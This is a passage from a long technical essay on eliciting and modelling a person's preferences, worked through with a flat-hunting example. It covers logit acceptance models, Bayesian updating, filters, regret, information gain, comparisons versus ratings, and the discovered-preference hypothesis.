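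Mistakes about β affect the strength of the conclusion more than its direction. When the person rejects flat A, the probability of w = 0.8 falls to 0.003 if the modeller assumes that β is 3, but only to 0.27 if the modeller assumes 0.2. A modeller who treats a distracted person as a careful one will therefore draw confident conclusions from very little evidence.

### Why more answers do not always help

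It might seem that enough answers would reveal the weights, the acceptance level and the steadiness separately. If the weights don't have to add up to one, they cannot. Multiplying out the exponent gives

β·(u − τ) = βw₁·quiet + βw₂·central − βτ

The probability of each answer depends only on the three products βw₁, βw₂ and βτ. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 with β = 1 and τ = 6 therefore predict the same answers as weights of 3 and 7 with β = 0.1 and τ = 60. Bierlaire makes this point about scale and weights in *Derivation of the logit model*, but warns that the scale still exists even when it cannot be estimated. The scale matters when a modeller uses weights estimated in a calm survey to predict what people do in a hurry.

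Rescaling the weights does not change their ratio, since 0.3 to 0.7 is the same as 3 to 7. Researchers therefore often report trade-offs instead of raw weights. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that one can either fix the size of the random errors and estimate all the weights, or fix the weight on cost and estimate the scale, which turns every other weight into an amount of money. If the weights do not vary randomly from person to person, both versions fit the data equally well and give the same valuations. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes that studies of school choice often use distance in place of money, and that utilities need a fixed zero point as well as a fixed scale. For instance, adding five points to every flat's score and five to τ changes none of her answers.

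Making the weights add up to one, as the example does, also fixes the scale. With enough varied flats, the modeller can then estimate w, τ and β separately. But everyone then has the same total weight, so the model cannot distinguish someone who cares deeply about where she lives but answers carelessly from someone who answers carefully but cares little, because both will have a low β.

A modeller who needs only the order of the options can make weaker assumptions. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) recover a person's ranking from repeated noisy rankings without knowing the exact shape of the error distribution, as long as they have an upper limit on its variance. The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference in utility to be detected, so halving that difference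 requires about four times as many rankings.

### An acceptance level that moves

All this has assumed that τ stays the same throughout the search. It may well not, since whether to accept a flat depends on what else she could find. *Effect of Modulating Activity of DLPFC and Gender on Search Behavior* gives a simple case in which each search costs 20 points and turns up an offer that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000. If the best offer so far is x, another search improves on it with probability (1000 − x)/1000, and by (1000 − x)/2 on average. Someone who wants the highest expected total should stop when the expected gain equals the cost:

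(1000 − x)² / 2000 = 20

This gives x = 800. If the cost falls to 5 points, x rises to 900. She now turns down an offer of 850 that she would have taken before, though she likes it just as much. The number of searches left also matters, and the model in *Prospection, Perseverance, and Insight in Sequential Behavior* uses both this number and the cost to compare an offer with the value of continuing to search.

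Suppose that the flat-hunter's weight on quiet, w, stays at 0.5, but her acceptance level, τ, rises from 5 in the first week to 7 in the sixth. Flat A has a utility of 6 for her, so she would accept it 73% of the time in the first week and 27% of the time in the sixth. A modeller who believes that τ is always 6 would have to infer a utility of 7 from the first figure and 5 from the second. Those utilities require w to be 0.67 and 0.33, so the modeller would wrongly conclude that her weight on quiet had halved.

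The modeller can detect this error by showing her flats that are central but not quiet. For example, she will accept a flat that scores 3 for quiet and 9 for central less often if her standards have risen, but more often if her weight on quiet has fallen. In the second case, the modeller's two estimates of w predict that her chance of accepting it will rise from 27% to 73%. Showing her only quiet flats can't distinguish the two explanations, because she will accept those less often in either case.

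Online dating offers some evidence that acceptance can drift in this way. In *A Rejection Mind-Set*, Pronk and Denissen (2020) had single people accept or reject photographs of potential partners one at a time. Across three studies, the chance of acceptance fell by 27% on average between the first photograph and the last. In the first study, 315 participants saw the photographs in random order, so the later ones were no less attractive on average. Most of the fall came within the first 13 photographs. In the second, 158 participants judged people who were actually available, and acceptance fell by a similar amount, but mostly after about the thirtieth photograph.

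Pronk and Denissen link the fall partly to declining satisfaction with the photographs. If so, participants may have started to like every face less, rather than raising their standards. We cannot tell which from accept-or-reject answers, because the formula contains only the difference u − τ. Lowering every utility u by one point has the same effect as raising the acceptance level τ by one.

Acceptance levels can also fall, for example when someone is running out of options. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, proposed that the level changes by the same amount with each option, so that for the i-th one

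τᵢ = a + b·i

A negative b means that the person becomes easier to please. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* compares this linear rule with one based on regret, under which a person accepts an option only if it is better than the best one she has already passed up. A modeller can put either rule into the logistic formula. The linear rule adds one more number to estimate, and the estimate will be poor if the agent shows all the quiet flats first and all the central ones later, because quietness then changes along with time.

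### When each answer is final

An older approach does not model the probability of error. It treats each answer as a constraint on her weights and discards all weights that violate it. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences Under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* uses this approach, with linear constraints on an additive utility function. The logistic model approaches the same rule as β grows, and reaches it when the noise parameter in *qEUBO* (2023) is zero.

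In the example, flat A has a utility of 3 + 6w. If she rejects it, its utility must be below 6, so w must be below 0.5, which rules out half the range. Accepting flat B, with a utility of 9 − 5w, implies only that w is below 0.6, which the modeller already knew. With two attributes, each answer divides a line of possible weights, while with more attributes it divides a many-sided solid, and the weights that remain are those consistent with every answer.

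This method is appealing because it is fast. It needs no value for β, and a few well-placed cuts can leave a very small region. But a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. Suppose her weight on quiet is really 0.8, but she rejects flat A by mistake because she is tired. She then answers correctly about flat C, which scores 2 for quiet and 9 for central, and flat D, which scores 8 for quiet and 2 for central.

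| Her answer | Values of w left by cutting | Logistic posterior for 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects A, by mistake | Below 0.50 | 0.572, 0.333, 0.095 |
| Rejects C, correctly | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.245, 0.530, 0.225 |
| Accepts D, correctly | None | 0.045, 0.457, 0.498 |

The danger is in the second row, where the modeller has narrowed w down to a range of 0.07 and seen no contradiction, yet the true value is far outside that range. A contradiction appears only with the next answer, and the method gives no way to tell which of the three answers to drop. The logistic model also starts badly, but it never rules out 0.8, and after two correct answers 0.8 is its most likely value.

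Such accidents are not rare. If one answer in twenty is a mistake, a series of twenty answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

Chajewska and colleagues kept a probability distribution but also treated each answer as a firm constraint. If a woman said she would take a particular gamble over a given outcome, her answer set an upper limit on that outcome's utility, and the program ruled out all higher values. Most of the questions were easy because they were far from the woman's point of indifference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.41 for the first question and 0.21 over twenty questions. This protects against errors caused by hesitation near that point, but not against those caused by misunderstanding the question.

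### Computing with many attributes

With three candidate weights, the update can be done on a pocket calculator. But real flats have a dozen attributes or more, and a grid with ten values for each of ten weights has ten billion points. There is usually no simple formula for the posterior either. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) points out that for yes-or-no answers about several weights, no known family of priors gives a posterior in the same family. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes exact computation of the posterior as extremely demanding.

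One can avoid the problem by not using weights. Austin and colleagues keep a separate distribution for each item, with one count of likes and another of dislikes. An item with no history has a mean utility of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 after one like or falls to 1/3 after one dislike. The update is exact, but liking one quiet flat doesn't change the estimate for another, so their system uses a language model to work out which other items each answer applies to.

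Those who keep the weights have to approximate the distribution, and one way is to spread many guesses, called particles, over the possible weights. Each particle is a complete set of weights, such as 0.3 on quiet, 0.5 on price and 0.2 on daylight, and has a share of the total probability. After each answer, the program multiplies every share by the likelihood of that answer under that particle's weights, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The two-flat example did this with three particles.

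Over time, a few particles end up with nearly all the probability. A common measure of this is one divided by the sum of the particles' squared shares of the probability. In the example it falls from 3 at the start to 2.2 after flat A and 1.8 after flat B, so the three particles are now equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted ones. To correct this, programs copy the particles with large shares, drop those with small ones and move the copies slightly apart. This may not be enough if no particle started near the true weights, and that risk grows with the number of attributes.

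*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), on teaching robots by having people compare the robots' movements, uses a related method. A program moves through the space of weights, following a rule that makes it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The weights it visits then approximate the whole distribution.

The other common approach replaces the posterior with a Gaussian (a bell curve), which takes little memory to store and little computation to update because it consists only of averages, spreads and correlations. Suppose the prior for w is a Gaussian centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The program finds the w where the posterior peaks and fits a new Gaussian to the shape of the peak. After she rejects flat A and accepts flat B, the new Gaussian is centred on 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.19, close to the three-candidate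 result.

Chajewska and colleagues needed an approximation because their hard constraints cut off parts of the bell curve. If an answer removes everything above 0.5 from the prior just described, the remaining half has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A full bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts about 9% of its probability above 0.5, which the answer had excluded. They used the approximate curve only to choose the next question, and used the correctly cut distribution to decide when to stop.

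*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* assumes that each yes or no reflects a hidden number, the difference in utility that the person felt between two options. If that number were known, updating a Gaussian would be simple. So the program draws many values that are consistent with the answer, updates the Gaussian for each, and averages the results. Other methods search a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses one such method, variational inference, to represent a person by a distribution over utility functions instead of a single one.

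A single Gaussian (bell curve) fits badly when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose some tenants want silence and others want to live above the bars. After a few ambiguous answers, the modeller may know that a tenant belongs to one of these groups but not which one. A Gaussian centred between the two peaks describes someone with moderate tastes, who may be the least likely kind of tenant. Chajewska and colleagues suggest a mixture of several Gaussians for populations with distinct clusters, but their sample of 51 women was too small to estimate one, so they reported results for a single Gaussian that ignored correlations between outcomes.

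## Using uncertain weights to choose, filter and ask

After two answers, the agent thinks the flat-hunter's weight on quiet, w, is 0.2 with probability 0.684, 0.5 with probability 0.282 and 0.8 with probability 0.034. Three new flats, C, D and E, have just come up (C and D are not the flats from the example of the mistaken rejection). An agent who wants to house her this week may pick a different flat from an agent who first wants to learn more about her. Her acceptance level τ is still 6, and β is still 1.

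### A filter that hides what may be the best flat

| Flat | Quiet | Central | Utility if w = 0.2 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.8 | Expected utility | Chance that she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 0.58 |

The expected utility is the sum of the three possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For C this is

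0.684·4.8 + 0.282·6.0 + 0.034·7.2 ≈ 5.2

The agent averages the chances of acceptance in the same way. For C, these chances are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, and their average is only 0.33 because the agent assigns a low probability to a weight of 0.8.

Suppose the agent hides every flat she has less than a 0.4 chance of accepting. She then never sees C, which is the best of the three if her weight is 0.8.

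This hardly matters if the posterior is right, because there is only a 3.4% chance that her weight is 0.8, and even then she could take E, which is 0.4 points worse. But the posterior depends on the prior as well as the two answers. If the agent had started with a probability of 80% on w = 0.8, the same answers would have left C with a 0.41 chance of acceptance, and C would have passed the filter.

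Hiding C also makes it slower to discover a mistake. Suppose that her weight really is 0.8, so that the agent's odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 0.2 are badly wrong. On average, it would take about 5 answers on flats like C to bring those odds down to even, 8 on flats like D and 73 on flats like E. An agent who hides C but keeps showing flats like D will therefore still notice the mistake, because she will reject more of them than the agent expects. An agent who shows only flats like E may never notice. (This leaves aside whether seeing only central flats might change what she wants.)

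The cut-off of 0.4 also needs a justification. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a study of software that suggests code to programmers, derives a cut-off from the time a programmer spends. It assumes that programmers spend longer writing code after rejecting a suggestion than after accepting and editing one. At some probability of acceptance, showing a suggestion then takes as much time as hiding it, and the software should hide any suggestion with a lower probability. For flats, 0.4 would be right if the burden of a viewing equalled two-fifths of what she gains from a flat she accepts. This method does not count what the agent learns from a rejection.

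### Which flat to recommend

The agent could recommend the flat with the highest expected utility, which is D. If the posterior is right, no other choice does better on average. Austin and colleagues use this rule to make recommendations in their conversational system.

An agent who doubts the posterior might prefer to limit the loss from a poor choice. For a given w, the regret of a flat is the utility she gives up by taking it instead of the best one available.

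| Flat | Regret if w = 0.2 | Regret if w = 0.5 | Regret if w = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| E | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Minimax regret chooses the flat whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is E, even though E is not the only best flat for any of the three weights. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. The rule is attractive because it limits the worst possible loss, which an average does not.

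*UCP-Networks* (2013) considers minimax regret reasonable when one has no probabilities for the weights, but this agent has them. Recommending E instead of D lowers the flat-hunter's expected utility by 0.8 points, to protect her in a case that the agent thinks is 3.4% likely. With these three flats and three weights, E has a higher expected utility than D only if a weight of 0.8 is more likely than a weight of 0.2. To prefer E, the agent would therefore have to think its own odds were wrong by a factor of 20.

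Regret can also determine when to stop asking questions. *RIGA* (2023) describes a procedure that asks questions one at a time until the minimax regret falls below a set tolerance. Suppose the agent treats each answer as final, as in the method that cuts away weights. Before her first answer, w could be anything from 0 to 1, and E is the minimax choice, with a largest regret of 2. Once she rejects flat A, w must be below 0.5. D is the best of the three flats for every such w, so the minimax regret is zero and the agent can stop. The agent still does not know whether w is 0.1 or 0.4, but would recommend D either way.

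That result holds only for these three flats. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small regret on one set of options does not generally carry over to another. Suppose the only flats available were E and one that scored 6 on both attributes. E would be at least as good whatever her weight, so the agent could recommend it without asking her anything. But it would then have learned nothing about her weight by the time new flats came up. The heart transplant study tries to estimate the weights themselves for each person, so that the utilities can be reused as the available policies change.

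### Which flat to show in order to learn

If she has time to view several flats, the agent may choose one for what her answer would reveal. The usual measure is the expected fall in entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p(w)·log₂ p(w)

When the three weights were equally likely, the entropy was 1.58 bits. After her answers to flats A and B, it is 1.06. If she now rejects C, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.83. If she accepts C, they become 0.49, 0.43 and 0.08, and the entropy rises to 1.32, because acceptance was the less likely answer. The average of the two entropies, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.99, so the expected gain from showing her C is about 0.07 bits.

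The expected gain is about 0.04 bits for D and 0.005 for E. Her answer to E reveals little because her chance of accepting it is similar for all three weights, between 0.55 and 0.69, whereas for C it ranges from 0.23 to 0.77. The agent would therefore learn most from C, the flat that the filter hides.

However, information is useful only if it leads to a better choice. The agent could therefore estimate how much her next answer would improve the recommendation. In this example, no single answer about these flats would change it. Even if she accepts C, D still has an expected utility of 6.9, against 6.4 for E. She would have to accept three flats like C in a row before the agent switched from D to E.

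*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes this problem in choosing the best few from a large pool, such as job applicants. A rule that values each evaluation by its immediate effect on the selection can get stuck, because a single yes or no can shift the estimates only by a limited amount. If no single answer would change the selection, the rule has no basis for choosing among evaluations, even when the selection is very uncertain.

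Their alternative first sets a cut-off so that the expected number of candidates above it equals the number wanted. For each candidate, it then calculates the expected size of the mistake if the candidate is on the wrong side. It chooses the evaluation that should most reduce the total of these expected mistakes relative to its cost. The method therefore favours candidates who are close to the cut-off and about whom little is known. Near the end of the budget, when few later choices are left to inform, it goes back to looking one step ahead.

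A simpler approach, Thompson sampling, is to draw one value of w at random from the posterior and show the flat that would be best if that value were true. The agent would show C 3.4% of the time and D 68.4%. The remaining 28.2% would be split between D and E, which tie if w is 0.5. As the agent becomes surer of her weight, it experiments less. Another approach, the upper confidence bound, is to show the flat whose utility could plausibly be highest. Here that is D, whose utility would be 7.4 if her weight were 0.2.

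Comparisons of these rules have not shown that any one is clearly best. Austin and colleagues tested five rules for choosing which item to ask about, using simulated users and collections of restaurants, films and recipes. Thompson sampling did well on restaurants and films, but on recipes it did worse than picking the item with the highest expected utility. The results for different rules often overlapped.

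Quanz, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning based co-creative design framework*, showed users 18 perfume bottles at a time and asked them to select the ones they liked. With simulated users who had a simple, fixed taste, such as a preference for thin bottles, choosing the bottles at random led to far fewer selections and slightly slower learning. A mixture worked well, with nine bottles chosen by Thompson sampling, four chosen at random, four that resembled bottles the user had already liked, and one that the model currently rated highest. The 13 people who tried this mixture soon found more bottles they liked, but felt that there were sometimes too many similar designs. These participants didn't try the other rules, so we don't know which rule people would have preferred.

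Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, used Thompson sampling with six people wearing a powered frame that moved their legs. Each person tried 30 gaits, compared each with the one before, and could suggest changes. The researchers then had each person compare their predicted favourite with four random gaits, without telling them that the test had begun. Four people preferred the predicted favourite all four times, one preferred it three times and one once. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the favourite all four times in one test out of 16, so the model's predictions were clearly better than chance. But beating random gaits does not show that the favourites were the best gaits available.

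### Yes or no, scores and comparisons

The agent can also change the form of the question. It could ask her to choose between two flats, or to score one out of ten, instead of asking whether she would accept one.

Under the logit curve with β still at 1, a choice between C and D would yield about 0.14 bits, twice as much as a yes or no to C. But she has to view two flats to make that choice, so the yield per viewing is about the same. Other pairs yield less, with 0.07 bits for D and E and 0.04 for C and E. If her scores varied as much as the judgements behind her yes-or-no answers, by about 1.8 points either way, a score for C would yield at most 0.09 bits, only slightly more than a yes or no.

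Yes-or-no answers don't separate very good options well. She would accept a flat with a utility of 9 about 95% of the time and one with a utility of 10 about 98% of the time, so two acceptances would hardly show which she prefers. If she compared them directly, she would pick the better one 73% of the time. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) gives the same reason for combining the two types of question. Ratings take little effort and quickly give a rough picture, but they measure every option against the same reference point. Comparisons take more effort and are most useful among the best options.

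Goldberger and Rudi make a similar argument. They treat a thumbs-up as a comparison with a hidden threshold, which corresponds to the acceptance level τ. They suggest using ratings early on, when most pairs would include at least one poor candidate, and comparisons later. They also warn that a method that chooses questions by a simple measure of uncertainty can favour ratings just because they give information about how good the candidates are on average, which doesn't help identify the best ones.

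Comparisons give no information about the average or the acceptance level, because only the difference between two utilities affects the answer. This helps if the flat-hunter's standards rise during the search, since her comparisons stay the same as long as her weights do. But the agent cannot tell from a comparison whether she would accept either flat. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, points out that the better option in any comparison may still be bad.

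Several studies have measured the effort involved. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each. In each experiment, everyone judged the same items, but some gave numbers while others chose between pairs. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven. People who compared distances between cities got 17% of the pairs wrong and took a median of 84 seconds. Those who estimated the distances gave numbers that put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, and they took 305 seconds.

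Most of these tasks had correct answers, which preferences do not. The task closest to preference was rating advertising taglines, for which Shah and colleagues could only measure how often people disagreed with one another. People disagreed 29% of the time when comparing taglines and 31% when scoring them. Comparisons may therefore have a much smaller advantage in accuracy for tastes than for facts, and some of the disagreement was presumably real difference in taste, not error.

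*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seems to contradict the finding on speed. Its 20 participants, who judged clips of simulated robots, gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The difference is partly due to how the studies measured speed. Shah and colleagues timed how long people took to finish a set of items, while the robot study counted answers. Each comparison covers two clips, so people who were comparing may have got through 17 clips a minute. On these figures, an agent trying to collect as many answers per minute as possible will prefer ratings, but one trying to get as many clips viewed as possible may not.

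Another problem with scores is that people use rating scales differently from one another, and even the same person may use a scale differently on another day (*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, 2017). A seven in the first week of a flat search may not mean the same as a seven in the sixth. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that star ratings were the most familiar method, but concluded that comparisons best reflected users' own preferences, although they required slightly more answers.

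Asking about every pair of options soon becomes impractical, since 12 flats make 66 pairs. The agent has to choose which pairs to ask about, or get more information from each answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) takes the second approach by recording how long people take to choose. In the decision model it uses, people choose more quickly when one option is much better for them, so a faster answer suggests a larger difference in utility. This takes no extra effort from the person, though a slow answer might also mean that she was distracted.

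### An assistant that plans day trips

So far, the agent has chosen from a list of finished flats. In design, a person builds a solution through many small changes, and an assistant can suggest the next one. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this with a simulated designer who planned a day trip of up to 12 hours in a city with 100 sights.

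At each step, the assistant recommended adding or removing one sight. The designer then made a change, which the assistant used to update its probabilities for the designer's utility function and way of making decisions. It stored these probabilities as weighted particles. The utility function combined the trip's cost with how enjoyable it was, based on time spent at the sights and time spent walking. The assistant was meant to choose its next recommendation by considering how much it would improve the trip and what the designer's response would reveal.

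The simulated designers had realistic weaknesses. They first picked a change of their own, looking only a few steps ahead, and then considered switching to the assistant's suggestion. If the result was worse than leaving the trip alone, they could do nothing. They made random errors in all three choices. A program worked out the shortest route through the chosen sights, but the designers used a rule of thumb to imagine adding a new sight to the existing route. They could therefore reject a good suggestion because they pictured a longer walk than they would get. The assistant's model allowed for this, so the assistant did not have to treat every rejection as a sign of dislike.

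De Peuter and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times. Over 100 steps, designers with the assistant improved their trips faster and ended up with better ones. The recommendation was a mild filter. It narrowed many possible changes to one worth considering, but the designer could ignore it and change anything else.

The assistant had a large advantage, though, because its model already allowed for every kind of designer in the simulation. The designers' utility functions were also given in advance, even though De Peuter and colleagues argue that real designers' goals develop as they work. The demonstration shows that an assistant can learn and help at the same time if its model of people is right, but it gives little idea of how well the assistant would work with a tourist in Paris.

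### Proposals that are hard to judge

People may also reject a proposal because they cannot easily tell whether it is good. The flat-hunter can quickly judge a flat like the ones she has lived in. She may turn down a houseboat that would suit her very well, because working out what life on it would be like is too much trouble. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this difficulty to the acceptance formula:

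P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ·(ΔV − ρ·g(d))))

ΔV is how much better the proposal is than what the person has now, and d is the distance between the two. The function g converts distance into difficulty, and ρ is how strongly difficulty counts against a proposal for this person. κ is the steadiness of her choices and plays the same role as β. The term ρ·g(d) works like an acceptance level that rises with distance.

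In their example, the value gain equals the distance, difficulty equals the distance squared, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The last column of the table below shows the Fisher information about ρ, which measures how sensitive the person's answer is to ρ. It equals κ²·g(d)²·p·(1 − p), where p is the chance of acceptance.

| Distance | Value gain minus difficulty | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
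|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | −7.5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The person is as likely to accept as to reject a proposal at distance 2, so her answer is hardest to predict there. But her answer reveals the most about ρ just beyond distance 3, where she accepts only about 17% of the time. A change slightly larger than distance 2 makes her answer depend more on ρ, and at first this outweighs the growing likelihood of rejection. Small changes reveal little about ρ because they are easy for everyone to judge, and huge ones reveal little because almost everyone rejects them.

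Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always one the person is more likely to reject than accept, as long as difficulty keeps growing and eventually far outgrows the value gain. An assistant that only makes proposals the person is likely to accept will therefore miss the most informative ones.

The proof concerns what an assistant can learn about ρ, not what it can learn about the person's tastes. In the flat example too, the most informative flat, C, was the one she was most likely to reject, but that depended on the two earlier answers. With the agent's initial even prior, she would have been equally likely to accept or reject C, and her answer would have given about 0.15 bits of information.

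Zhu and colleagues simulated users on a simple map to see whether this matters for planning. A shared corridor two steps long led to four branches, each four steps long. The user wanted to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant did not know which. The assistant could make five proposals, each to move to any point on the map, and the user moved there if they accepted.

When distant proposals were hard to judge, a user would accept a jump straight to the end of the right branch only about 21% of the time, because the six-step jump had a value gain of 9.5 but a difficulty of 10.8. They would almost never accept a jump to the end of a wrong branch. Assistants that looked one step ahead still kept proposing jumps to the ends of branches, and users accepted about one in twenty of the first ones. Two moves of three steps would have had a combined difficulty of only 5.4.

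A second task had two goals and two intermediate points, and the assistant could make two proposals. Users valued the right goal at 5 and the wrong one at 4, so they would readily accept either, and their answer revealed little about which they preferred. The intermediate points were worth less, 1 on the way to the right goal and −3 on the way to the wrong one, but proposing them revealed more about which goal users preferred.

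The table shows how often different assistants got the user to the right place, over 200 runs of each task.

| Assistant | Map with four branches | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two steps ahead, ignoring what the first answer will teach it | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead, allowing for what the first answer will teach it | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Knows the user's preferences from the start | 99.0% | 99.5% |

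The third row shows the assistant that Zhu and colleagues propose. In the task with two goals, it always began with an intermediate point and used the answer to choose between the goals. This is good evidence that planning to learn can help, though the task was designed to reward it. Users' average final value also rose only slightly, from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was almost as good as the right one.

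On the map with four branches, the proposed assistant did much better than the one that looked a single step ahead, but 25 percentage points worse than a simpler one. The simpler assistant also learned from each real answer, but ignored future learning when choosing a proposal. Zhu and colleagues report this result in an appendix and explain that users' answers on this map are informative anyway, which makes planning to learn partly redundant. Redundancy could explain why planning to learn didn't help, but not why the assistant did so much worse with it. In this task, looking further ahead and allowing for difficulty helped, while planning to learn seems to have done harm.

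Allowing for difficulty did not always help either. Assistants that looked one step ahead did at least as well as the proposed one when distant proposals were easier to judge. They also matched it when the shared corridor was valuable enough in itself.

All the users in these tests were simulated, and they followed the same acceptance formula that the assistant used to interpret their answers. The assistant also kept exact probabilities for a limited grid of possible users, which would not be feasible for an open-ended design problem. The formula's distance can be counted in steps on a map, but it is harder to measure for computer programs. How hard a change is to judge may depend on which other parts of the program rely on it, and a one-line change can be harder to check than a new page of code.

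## The case that people discover their preferences by trying things

A flat-hunter who turns down a houseboat because she can't picture living on it could rent one for a month to find out whether she likes it. On the discovery view, people learn much of what they want by trying things, so their early choices are partly guesses.

The best-known version of this idea is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that each person has coherent preferences but does not always express them in her choices, because biases can sway her when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, she arrives at "considered choices" that reflect what she wanted all along. Experience can teach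 her about her own tastes, which Braga and Starmer call value learning in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005), and about her circumstances, which they call institutional learning.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott was treating rational choice as needing no explanation and leaving psychology to explain only the exceptions. He compared this with the study of eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog, and this mistake shows that they use blur to judge distance. Someone who studied only the mistakes would never explain how people see accurately. Plott's hypothesis also needs a limit on how much experience is required, because otherwise a defender can blame any inconsistency on inexperience.

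### What it costs to try something

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, model a person who is born not knowing her tastes and learns them by consuming things. Each time she tries something new, she gives up something she already knows she likes.

Suppose that the flat-hunter rents by the month. She knows that a central flat is worth 6 to her each month. She has never lived anywhere quiet, and thinks a quiet flat would be worth 9 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Its expected value is 4.5, so a month's trial costs her 1.5. If the quiet flat turns out to be worth 9, she stays and gains 3 in every later month. If not, she moves back. Before the trial, the expected gain is therefore 0.75 for each later month, and the trial is worthwhile if she will be renting for more than two months afterwards. In general, she should try the unknown flat if

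n·p·(h − k) > k − m

where n is the number of later months, p is the chance that the unknown flat is the better one, h is its value in that case, k is the value of the known flat, and m is the expected value of the unknown one. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | Cost of the trial | Expected gain per later month | Later months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.75 | More than 2 |
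| The central flat is worth 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | More than 5 |
| The chance that quiet is worth 9 is only 1/10 | 2.4 | 0.3 | More than 8 |
| Quiet is worth 12 with probability 1/4, otherwise 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | More than 1 |
| The shortest lease is six months | 9 | 0.75 | More than 12 |

In the fourth row, she expects the same from a quiet flat on average but is less sure, which makes it more attractive to try. She can always move back if she dislikes it, so the added uncertainty increases only the upside. Impatience makes trying it less attractive. If each month matters to her only 60% as much as the month before, all the later months together count as much as 1.5 months now, and she will never try the quiet flat however long she rents.

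Delaney and colleagues prove similar results for a wider range of cases. A person is less likely to learn her taste for things that are rare, expensive or unpromising at first sight, and less likely to learn her tastes if she is poor, averse to risk or has little time left. The results depend on trials having a minimum useful size, which Delaney and colleagues call a nibble. Nobody could learn whether they like apples from a single atom of one. If they could, trying things would cost almost nothing and people would learn all their tastes. The nibble is especially large for a home, since an hour's viewing reveals little about what it is like to sleep there.

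In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, two complete searches through the same flats lead to the same estimate of the person's tastes. If trials require a sacrifice, however, a search may never be complete, and the discovery view no longer predicts that two searches will always lead to the same estimate. Suppose the flat-hunter has four months left after any trial. She will try a quiet flat if the best home she knows is worth 6 to her, but not if she has found one worth 7. The order in which she finds flats can therefore permanently affect her beliefs about quiet, even though her taste for it is the same in both searches. An observer who saw only the two final rankings might conclude that she had constructed her preferences.

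Varying a person's later options makes it easier to tell whether she is choosing something partly to learn if she likes it. If she takes a quiet flat for a month when she could stay on afterwards, but a central flat when she has to leave town, part of the quiet flat's appeal must be what she would learn. Cooke's *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) builds a theory on such choices, where each option pairs something to consume now with a menu to choose from later. These choices are enough to identify both what the person is unsure about and how she learns. *Learning the Krepsian State* (2016), by Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, also treats consumption as exploration. Its title refers to David Kreps, who had explained the wish to keep one's options open by uncertainty about future tastes. Delaney and colleagues object that theories of this kind either make learning effectively free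 or do not address whether people ever finish learning.

### An experiment with made-up fruit

In a later version of *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online game with 646 participants to see what people leave untried. In each round, participants spent a small budget on bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points and appeared in either a quarter or half of the rounds. Participants did not know these values at first. They were given a guess for each fruit, which was its true value plus a random number. Once they bought one unit of a fruit, they could see its true value from then on. They earned a dollar for every thousand points.

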